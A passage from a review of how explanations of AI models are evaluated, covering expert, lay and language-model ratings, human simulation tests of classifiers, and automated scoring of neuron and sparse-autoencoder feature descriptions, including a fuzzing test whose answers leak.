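Baer and colleagues also describe a follow-up on architectural styles, in which wrong explanations reduced people's accuracy while they worked with the AI and left them worse at the task when they later worked alone. People who learn the subject from an explanation may not be able to recognize its errors, so a high rating from them could mean that the explanation has taught them something false.

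The most detailed comparison of ratings, rather than decisions, concerns answers to health questions. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group saw 25 questions in its own field, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the weaker GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and with GPT-4 64% of the time, while the psychologists agreed with each other 72% of the time and with GPT-4 60% of the time. With two options, chance agreement is at least 50% if raters lean the same way, so kappa is at most about .50 among the dietitians and .44 among the psychologists, and at most about .28 and .20 between each group and GPT-4.

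Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, or one question in 25. It sometimes lowered agreement on particular qualities. For example, agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%.

The experts' comments suggest that they noticed errors GPT-4 often missed. One psychologist, for example, called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 gave more weight to whether an answer followed the instructions. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts liked short, well-organized answers that a worried patient could take in.

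Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same pairs to ten lay people per field from Prolific. They predicted that lay people would agree with the model, because companies often train language models on lay people's preferences. In *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) summarize the result as showing that lay people often agree closely with language models on specialist topics, while experts disagree more. The expert persona slightly increased GPT-4's agreement with the experts but reduced its agreement with the lay people.

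The percentages are imprecise because each group had ten people, and the texts were answers rather than explanations of a model. The direction of the result still matters for anyone who replaces a crowd with a language model. A researcher who checks the language model's ratings against lay people's will find that they match and may conclude that it is a good judge, even though both could be making the same mistakes.

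Knowledge also affects how much detail people want. In an earlier study with 22 users of a tool that rates privacy policies, Freiberger and colleagues found that users with prior knowledge tended to want specific, extensive explanations, while others wanted a quick summary. A crowd made up mainly of people who want quick summaries would vote against explanations that users with prior knowledge needed.

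### Doctors and a doctored explanation

Subject experts can find an explanation plausible even when it misstates why the model gave its answer. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to rate explanations of a statistical model's diagnoses for ten real patients who had lost consciousness. The model classified each case as an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which looks like an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. On average, the doctors rated their experience with such diagnoses at 4 out of 5 and their experience with AI at 1.71.

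One type of explanation named two of the patient's features as the reason for the diagnosis. The researchers started with the two features that LIME ranked as most important to the model. If medical experts had not listed one of these as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less important feature from the experts' list. The doctors rated this type the most plausible and the easiest to understand of the three they saw. They could not have detected a swap from the explanation, because every replacement was medically sensible.

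The doctors rated the explanations as plausible, but most would not have used a similar one with a colleague. In interviews, they said that nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were, so they did not know whether to trust them. They also found it odd that easy and difficult cases got the same kind of explanation. Their plausibility ratings did not measure their willingness to rely on the explanations, and a study that collected only those ratings would have produced too optimistic a result.

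The doctors were also inconsistent about what makes a good explanation. When the researchers asked them to explain their own diagnoses, they often did so by ruling out the alternatives, but they gave low scores to generated explanations that did the same. The generated explanations followed a fixed template, so the doctors may have disliked the execution rather than the approach. Still, a rating of one example is weak evidence about the type of explanation people want.

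### Experts in machine learning

People who understand models might be better judges of faithfulness because they know, for example, that a classifier can rely on a signature or a patch of sky. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Ehsan and Riedl reported early signs that people familiar with technical aspects of computing perceived explanations differently, mainly in how understandable they found them and how much confidence the explanations gave them. They did not set out to study this difference, and suggested testing it by giving the same explanations to two groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars.

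*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2021) later compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons. Technical training changed how people interpreted explanations, but it did not stop them from being impressed by explanations that merely looked precise.

The machine-learning researchers who rated features for Marks and colleagues made mistakes too. The advantage of such specialists is that they know which further tests to run, but rating tasks usually don't let them run any.

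In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues compared what explainable AI experts and crowdworkers think makes an explanation good, without showing them explanations to rate. They surveyed 35 experts and 32 Mechanical Turk workers with investing experience. Both groups imagined using an AI for various purposes, such as making a decision or checking that the system complied with the law, and rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5. The workers considered only an investment assistant, while each expert considered one of five applications.

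Experts and workers both rated faithfulness highest, at 4.30 and 4.38 respectively. They differed most on personalization, which workers rated at 3.88 and experts at 3.14. Workers also cared more about coherence, meaning consistency with what they already knew (3.71 against 3.23), and less about compactness (2.98 against 3.45). The groups differed statistically in their pattern of ratings across the criteria, but not in their overall level. The workers had completed a training exercise that defined every criterion, so an untrained crowd might not have rated faithfulness highest.

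The disagreement over coherence matters because workers can check whether an explanation fits their own beliefs, but not whether it reflects how the model works. They can therefore want faithful explanations and still give the highest ratings to unfaithful ones.

### Crowdworkers who use AI

All of this assumes that the ratings come from people. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when they summarized research abstracts. A follow-up by some of the same researchers put the share at around 30% for a similar task. The share fell by about half when they asked workers not to use a model and made using one harder, for example by blocking copying and pasting.

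These estimates date from the early days of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to the share today. They also come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Clicking one of five stars is usually quicker than asking a chatbot, so workers may cheat less on ratings. But an AI agent that can operate a browser can complete a whole questionnaire by itself, and blocking copy and paste might not stop it.

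The usual quality checks may not detect workers who use a model to answer. In ACORN, agreement rose slightly when GPT-4o replaced one of five raters, so a researcher who looked only at alpha would have thought the group slightly better. If several workers consult the same model, agreement may rise further while the number of independent opinions falls. For example, if three of five raters paste in the same model's answer, the group has only three independent opinions, and that answer wins every majority vote.

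Studies that use human ratings to validate a language-model judge can also overstate agreement if some workers secretly use the same model. Suppose the judge agrees with unaided workers 64% of the time, but a third of the workers always give the model's answer. The measured agreement would be 76%. Asking workers to explain their ratings, which researchers sometimes do to encourage care, could make this worse because workers may use the model to write the explanations.

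## People predicting the model from its explanations

Prediction tests measure how often people correctly predict the model's outputs from its explanations, rather than what they think of those explanations. A convincing explanation scores well only if it helps people predict correctly.

In forward simulation, participants study some of the model's inputs and outputs with explanations, then predict its outputs on new inputs. For the film-review classifier, they might read 16 reviews, each with the classifier's label and a highlight on the words that supposedly determined it, and then guess the labels of 16 new ones. If the highlights are on Dan's sign-off, an attentive participant will look for it in the new reviews and get nearly all of them right. Highlights on words of praise would instead lead the participant to expect a positive label for any glowing review, which is wrong whenever the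 author isn't Dan.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. Suppose the researcher deletes the sign-off from Dan's review. Someone who saw the highlight on "wonderful" will predict that the label stays positive, while someone who saw the highlight on the sign-off will correctly predict that it turns negative. The result depends on which change the researcher makes. If the researcher instead replaces "acting" with "directing", both people will correctly predict a positive label.

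### Four controls

Correct predictions don't by themselves show that an explanation helped. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first simulation tests to combine four controls for this problem.

They tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained. In the version Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, people saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, which often reveals the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, can include the model's predicted probability. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe a method that highlights the first word of a text when the output is one class and the second word when it is the other. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every output without learning anything about the model.

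Examples alone can teach people a lot, and some participants would notice Dan's sign-off without any highlights. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people's predictions after they had studied plain examples, then again after they had studied the same examples with explanations, and counted only the improvement in the explanations' favor.

As another control, Hase and Bansal balanced the model's right and wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanations and gives the correct answer to each question will predict 90% of its outputs. They chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which cuts this person's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half the changes left the model's output the same.

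Finally, participants had to answer every question. Suppose an explanation gives a rule that is always right but applies to only 5 of 100 reviews. People who can skip the other 95 will score 100%, while people who have to guess on them will score about 52.5%, which better reflects how few reviews the rule covers.

### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal used text and tabular data. For the text, a neural network labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For the tabular data, another network used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

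The five explanation methods were LIME, Anchor, Decision Boundary, Prototype and Composite. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that would flip the model's output. Prototype is itself a classifier that labels an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows people the closest one. Composite combines the other four methods.

The participants were 32 undergraduates rather than crowdworkers, and all had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They were paid $15 an hour and took the tests in person after training and a screening test. Some came back to be tested on a second method and kind of data, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

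Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the model's outputs on text and 71% on tabular data. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the responses from the first two by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
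| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Composite | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

Only LIME's change on tabular data (p = .014) and Prototype's in the counterfactual test (p = .032) were statistically distinguishable from zero. Even these are weak evidence, since one of 20 comparisons should fall below .05 by chance if no method works. The study could also have missed methods that do work, because the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so a real gain of five points would usually have gone undetected.

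Individual items show how an explanation can help or fail. The model gave a positive label to the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." In the changed version, "sucks" became "bothers" and "has" became "looks". LIME had given most of the weight to "funny" and "moment", which remained, so a reader could work out that the label would stay positive. Among students who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three of six to five of six. For another sentence, Anchor attributed a positive label to the single word "bittersweet", which was replaced by "teary" in the changed version. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help students predict the new label.

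### Whether ratings predicted usefulness

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the model "thought what it did", and Hase and Bansal told them to do so regardless of whether the model was right. In the counterfactual test, each student rated an explanation and predicted the model's output for a changed version of the same input, so the researchers could check whether students predicted better with explanations they rated highly.

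The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a correct prediction changes with the rating. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. On tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. The researchers again found no clear relationship after adjusting for some people's tendency to give higher ratings than others.

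The study found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, which is weaker than evidence that they don't. If each extra rating point went with five more points of accuracy, accuracy would be about 20 points higher with explanations rated 6 than with those rated 2, and ratings would be quite informative. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out an association. The Composite explanations give some reason to doubt that there is one. They were among the highest rated on both kinds of data, yet they raised accuracy by only 3.80 points on text and 0.33 on tabular data, and neither gain was significant.

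The students had more training than most crowdworkers, and they rated explanations while trying to use them. This study can't show whether ratings from people who only glance at an explanation are even less informative, though that seems plausible.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, and criticized two features of Hase and Bansal's design. The students always took the test without explanations before the one with them, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. They also saw the true labels, which could have distracted them from what the model did. Colin and colleagues left out the true labels and assigned each participant to only one condition.

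In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without heat maps. They could look back at the images they had studied, because Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned. One comparison group got no heat maps. Another got heat maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier, to check whether a heat map of any kind would make people pay more attention.

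The usefulness of a method after *K* training images is the ratio

Utility-*K* = (accuracy with explanations) / (accuracy without explanations)

and the overall score summarizes this ratio across the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the heat maps made no difference. Stars mark scores significantly above the group with no heat maps.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
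| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, not the animal. As with the classifier that relies on Dan, a faithful explanation of it looks wrong. By the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people without heat maps. They could not have done this by recognizing the animals, because the classifier was wrong on half the images. Testing prediction has an important advantage over ratings, because a heat map on the snow may look like a bad explanation but still help people who take it seriously predict the classifier.

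The leaf classifier separated two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart, and heat maps helped there too. They did not help with the third classifier, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not what about those parts mattered. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the classifier relies on their shape, size or color. In support of this, they found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike.

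The study compared these results with Deletion, an automatic faithfulness score computed by removing the pixels a heat map ranks as most important and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. The score's relationship with usefulness was weak and possibly negative. In the two scenarios where heat maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this score.

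The comparison does not show that faithful explanations are less useful, because it covers only six methods and Deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Researchers have to replace the removed pixels with something, such as gray, and methods that make the same replacement in their own calculations have an advantage.

### When prediction is too hard

People can learn something true about a model and still be unable to predict its output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that people could simulate a model of property prices that used two features but not one that used eight. Someone may know that a sea view raises the price but be unable to add up eight such effects in their head.

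Arora and colleagues therefore added an easier task. Crowdworkers guessed whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label. They could rephrase it or change incidental details, such as by replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not change what it said about the stay. They saw highlights on 20 training reviews but not on the 10 test reviews, and they took a test after every two training reviews so they had less to remember. People can tell real hotel reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, so their own ability to spot fakes didn't help them much in predicting the classifiers, which were right almost 90% of the time.

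No type of highlight clearly improved predictions. For a simple linear classifier, people who trained with its actual word weights correctly predicted 54.5% of its outputs, compared with 53.1% for people without highlights. But those who had seen the weights were better at editing, which a prediction test alone would not have shown. On the test reviews, they lowered the classifier's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others.

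For the second classifier, BERT, highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not make people better at lowering its confidence. Word weights and cue words from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. The linear model could at best approximate what BERT does, but its word weights and cue words were general rules that people could apply to the next review.

### A language model's explanations of itself

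Other research has shown that language models' explanations of their own answers are often unfaithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations still help people predict what a model will do. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often.

The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question. The robot was GPT-4, which is now well out of date. In the first phase, they saw only the question and answer. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either the reasoning it wrote before answering or a justification it wrote afterwards. They had to predict the robot's answer even if they thought that answer was wrong, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

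Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points if the predictions were independent. The explanations made people at most slightly better at predicting but much more confident, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38. People who rated these explanations by how well they felt they understood the robot would probably have rated them far too highly.

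The gain also depended on the follow-up question. On the three sets of new questions that language models wrote freely, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The other four sets came from specific edits. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the edit added a relevant fact, by 4 when it replaced a key word, and by 2 when it changed a quantifier, such as "all" to "some". It also rose by 4 when the edit reversed an assumption in the original question, but only from 36% to 40%, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps many volunteers expected the robot to repeat its first answer, although the researchers had designed these questions to reverse it. With 100 predictions per set, these differences are all imprecise.

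The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a general criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one volunteer read in GPT-4's explanation that programs provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict its answer about whether students were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't cover the condition that the follow-up changed, and some were misleading. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, concluded that the model would answer that police work is dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

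Hong and Roth conclude that even unfaithful explanations can help people predict a model's behavior. The data from people support this only weakly, but the idea is reasonable. An explanation written after the fact might still show what information the model has about a topic, which is often enough to guess its next answer.

### Predicting the AI and deciding for oneself

Outside a laboratory, people need to decide whether to follow an AI's advice. Few need to predict its output, since they can just look at it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues argue that prediction tests can mislead because they force people to study explanations they might otherwise ignore.

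Two experiments on Mechanical Turk used 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized. Each participant who got explanations saw both kinds.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment, and 62% said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar plates. In the second, a realistic task, people made their own judgments with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with ingredients, so they were better at spotting errors with the explanation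 they liked less. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers suspect that ingredient lists took more thought than similar plates. On this account, people who had to study the explanations preferred the plates because they were easier, while people who could ignore the explanations found a list of ingredients impressive and followed the AI's advice. This fits a further study in which 11 people made their own judgments while thinking aloud, which presumably made them consider the explanations more carefully. Eight of them preferred the similar plates.

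The results cast more doubt on preferences than on predictions as a measure of explanations. Preferences reversed between the two tasks, and in the realistic task participants preferred the wrong kind of explanation. Prediction accuracy was 64% with both kinds, so the prediction test missed a difference between them but did not favor the wrong one.

It was also a weak prediction test. Participants saw explanations of the same outputs they were predicting, and the researchers told them how much fat each plate contained. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the model would answer correctly would have scored about 75%, better than the participants did. A test with Hase and Bansal's controls might have found a difference.

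A defender of prediction tests can also argue that prediction is a minimum test of understanding. Colin and colleagues hold that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output on new inputs. If someone has studied 50 explanations and still can't predict what the model will do next, it is unclear what they have understood. Measuring whether people make better decisions can't replace this test, because Jacovi and Goldberg's random punctuation marks would improve decisions without teaching anyone how the model works.

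This reply seems right about explanations meant to convey how a model works, although Arora and colleagues' editing results suggest that the minimum should sometimes be lower than full prediction. But a hospital that wants to know whether doctors will make fewer mistakes with an AI still has to test the diagnoses they make with it.

### Other ways to predict correctly

Some researchers use prediction tests to measure faithfulness. *Calibrating Trust...*, a 2022 paper on question-answering systems, used one to judge how closely explanations matched the underlying model. But these tests directly measure how useful explanations are for prediction, and an explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful.

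Suppose the classifier relies on Dan's sign-off, and every review by Dan contains the word "wonderful" while few other reviews do. People who see "wonderful" highlighted will learn to look for it, and will predict the classifier almost perfectly on ordinary reviews, because the word and the sign-off nearly always occur together. The highlight helps them predict the classifier even though it is wrong about what the classifier uses.

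Participants can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation's content. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an example from a related task. In it, 796 people on Mechanical Turk looked at explanations of two models of Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought was more accurate. Some of the explanations were random numbers. People who saw these chose correctly 49.5% of the time with one version of the data, about what guessing would produce, and 60.2% of the time with the other. The screen also showed each model's error on one listing, and choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of ten cases with the first version and six of ten with the second. The researchers suspect that many people chose this way, despite instructions not to. Without the random explanations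 for comparison, a score of 60% would have looked like evidence that an explanation worked.

An explanation that reveals the model's answer helps people predict it only if they can read the explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues tested this in *HIVE* with BagNet, an image classifier that makes a heat map for each class and chooses the class whose map shows the most evidence. Mechanical Turk workers saw four of these maps for a photograph of a bird, without the species names, and tried to pick the map for the class BagNet had chosen. Although the maps contained all the information needed, workers picked correctly only 50% of the time when BagNet was right about the bird and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. A low score can therefore mean that a faithful explanation is hard to read.

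Replacing the participants with language models doesn't remove these problems. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also score well by solving the task themselves or by using leaked labels. With either kind of participant, researchers can make the test more informative by choosing inputs on which rival explanations imply different outputs. For the film-review classifier, these would include reviews by Dan that don't contain the word "wonderful" and reviews by other people that do.

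## Language models predicting activations from a description

Oikarinen and colleagues paid workers to label images so that they could check descriptions of neurons against the neurons' activations. Doing this for every feature of a sparse autoencoder would be very expensive, since some autoencoders have millions. Most researchers therefore use a language model to predict from a description when the unit will activate.

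Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. Atkinson and Feucht go through its steps in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), their notes for a university seminar.

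The researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and recorded each neuron's activation on every token (a word or part of a word). They gave GPT-4 the 20 passages that activated a neuron most, and it wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. A separate copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token in a set of test passages.

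The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the test tokens.

Suppose a neuron in the film-review classifier activates equally on each word of "Five stars from Dan" and on nothing else. In a 20-word review by Dan, a simulator given the description "praise" might predict activity on "wonderful", "Five" and "stars", which would score .49. A simulator given "Dan's sign-off" would score 1. Most people would find "praise" more plausible, but plausibility doesn't affect the score.

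The first scores were mostly low. OpenAI's shorter summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which has the same title, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least .8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Part of the problem was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. When the researchers searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, the combinations they found scored .718 on average, compared with .147 for the layer's single neurons. The search was designed to raise the score, so some improvement was inevitable, but an improvement this large suggests that single neurons were often the wrong thing to describe.

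Bills and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might write descriptions that helped another copy of GPT-4 predict activations but made no sense to people, so they had contractors evaluate the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht report that the contractors preferred the ones with higher scores. This suggests that high-scoring descriptions made sense to people, but it is weaker evidence that they were accurate, because people can prefer the better of two bad descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activated on all the text that fit GPT-4's descriptions and on no other text. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

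### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this effort is unnecessary for sparse autoencoders. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a description should mainly indicate whether the feature activates at all.

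EleutherAI, a research group, proposed two cheaper tests that ask yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer, a language model, is given a description and a passage and predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are on the active tokens in passages that activate the feature, and on other tokens in passages that don't. EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

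The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature activates on "stars" when it is part of a rating, but not in "the stars of the film". The description "the word 'stars'" would do well in fuzzing, because the marks in activating passages would all be on that word. It would do worse in detection if some of the non-activating passages mentioned film stars. Conversely, a description can do well in detection without identifying the word that activates the feature, because the scorer only has to recognize the right kind of passage. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

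Both tests include text that doesn't activate the feature, so they avoid the main problem with ratings of top examples, which measure only recall. But they usually draw this text at random, so it contains few near misses. In the earlier example, a neuron activated on 20 corgis among 10,000 images, which included 480 other dogs. A scorer given the description "dog" would accept every corgi and wrongly accept only about 5% of the other images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating and non-activating examples, would be about .98 for "dog" and .85 for "animal", compared with .5 for guessing.

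### Features that miss matching text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for near misses directly. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated it and asked the model to write ten more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. For example, a feature that appears to be about watermelons should activate on a new sentence about watermelons.

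The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and kept the 2,061 that were common enough to test and still activated on shortened passages. Of these, 1,347 looked easy to describe, with an automated interpretability score of at least .9. But 82 of the 1,347, or about 6%, activated on no more than half of the new passages they should have responded to, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The 6% figure could be different among the nearly four-fifths of the sample that the researchers left out.

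People checked whether some new passages had failed to activate a feature because they differed from examples that did. They compared each passage with those examples without knowing where the passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". For passages that had activated the feature, they rated 83% "indistinguishable".

Tian and colleagues generated the new passages from examples instead of descriptions, so their test evaluated the features, not the wording of descriptions. In early trials, adding descriptions to the prompt had made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. If a feature fails to activate on half of the passages about watermelons for no apparent reason, "watermelons" is a misleading description, but there may be no better short one.

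### Agreement with people

Researchers who use a language model as the scorer often check its answers against people's. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *C2R*, a paper on a new way to train sparse autoencoders. They recruited three people at a university, who each studied passages that activated a feature, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would also activate it. Each person did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. GPT-5-mini made predictions for the same texts from descriptions that a language model had written.

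On average, GPT-5-mini's predictions matched a person's 97.3% of the time. The researchers also scored each feature by the share of predictions that were correct, once using people's predictions and once using GPT-5-mini's. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged .74 and ranged from .63 to .86.

The high match rate partly reflects how easy the texts were. In one example from the paper, the feature responds to words for round shapes. Five of the 15 texts plainly mention something round or circular, nine have nothing to do with shapes, and only one, about the "eleventh round" of a sports series, takes any thought. If a third of all the texts fit, two judges would agree 56% of the time by chance, and a match rate of 97.3% would give a kappa of about .94. Chance therefore doesn't explain the agreement, but the judges in this example only had to decide whether a text mentions round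 things, which almost any competent reader can do.

The correlation is lower because the features' scores were close together. Autoencoders of the same types averaged about .92 in the main experiment, and with 15 texts per feature, one different answer changes a score by nearly .07. A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 of the 450 answers differed, which was enough to reduce the correlation to .74. GPT-5-mini is therefore a good substitute for a person making these predictions, but its scores are less reliable for deciding which of two good features is easier to describe.

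Agreement with people also doesn't show that a description is accurate. The annotators wrote their own descriptions and never judged the language model's. If a feature is described as responding to round things but ignores half of them, a person and GPT-5-mini will probably make the same wrong predictions about it. These shared mistakes raise the match rate but lower the feature's score, because the score depends on the recorded activations. The image study by Oikarinen and colleagues checked rankings more directly, and found that workers and an automated scorer ranked description methods in nearly the same order.

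### The same feature with a different score

A feature's score also depends on choices that have little to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the description, or the wording of the description.

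They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time it is scored, and values below .5 are poor by a common guideline. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. The table lists the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
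|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | .03 / .16 | .15 / .41 | .08 / .02 |
| Random draw of examples | −.02 / −.05 | .18 / .07 | .35 / .16 |
| Model writing the description | .57 / .44 | .75 / .85 | .30 / .13 |
| Wording of the description | .86 / .93 | .82 / .93 | .24 / .27 |

The low figures for different collections of text may partly reflect real differences, since a feature may behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. That can't explain why the order of the simulation scores changed almost completely with a new random draw from the same collection. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Choosing the best-scoring features to study therefore means choosing them largely by luck.

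The last row shows how much scores changed when the researchers reworded a description without changing its meaning. Simulation and detection scores changed little, which is an advantage over human ratings that go up when a description is well written. Fuzzing scores changed a lot, so a method could do better or worse in fuzzing because of how it phrases its descriptions.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three autoencoder designs and found that the choice of design accounted for less variation than the four other choices combined. On Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design accounted for less than 7%. They conclude that researchers can't safely compare scores from different papers.

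That conclusion seems right, although the low reliability of single features is not the best argument for it. Averaging over 250 features mostly cancels out random variation between draws, but not differences that affect all the features at once. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from .567 to .705 depending on the collection of text, so two papers could report quite different averages for the same autoencoder. The researchers recommend that papers name the text collection and the model that wrote the descriptions, say how many draws they used, and report at least one measure of stability.

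### A test that gives away its answers

In some tests, a simple rule that doesn't use the description can score better than a language model. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this in fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions and their scores. The main sample had 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 test runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical test had 20 passages that activated the feature and five that did not.

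The problem starts when the software crops each passage. It keeps the token on which the feature activates most and the eight tokens on either side, which put the strongest activation on the ninth of 17 tokens in 91.3% of activating passages. The software then marks the strongly active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. A non-activating passage has no active tokens to mark, so the software chooses positions with a random-number generator. Because it resets the generator each time, the marks fall in the same places in every such passage, and almost never on the ninth token.

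One can therefore answer "yes" whenever the center token is marked and "no" otherwise. This rule had a balanced accuracy of .979, compared with .838 for the language models, which had read the descriptions.

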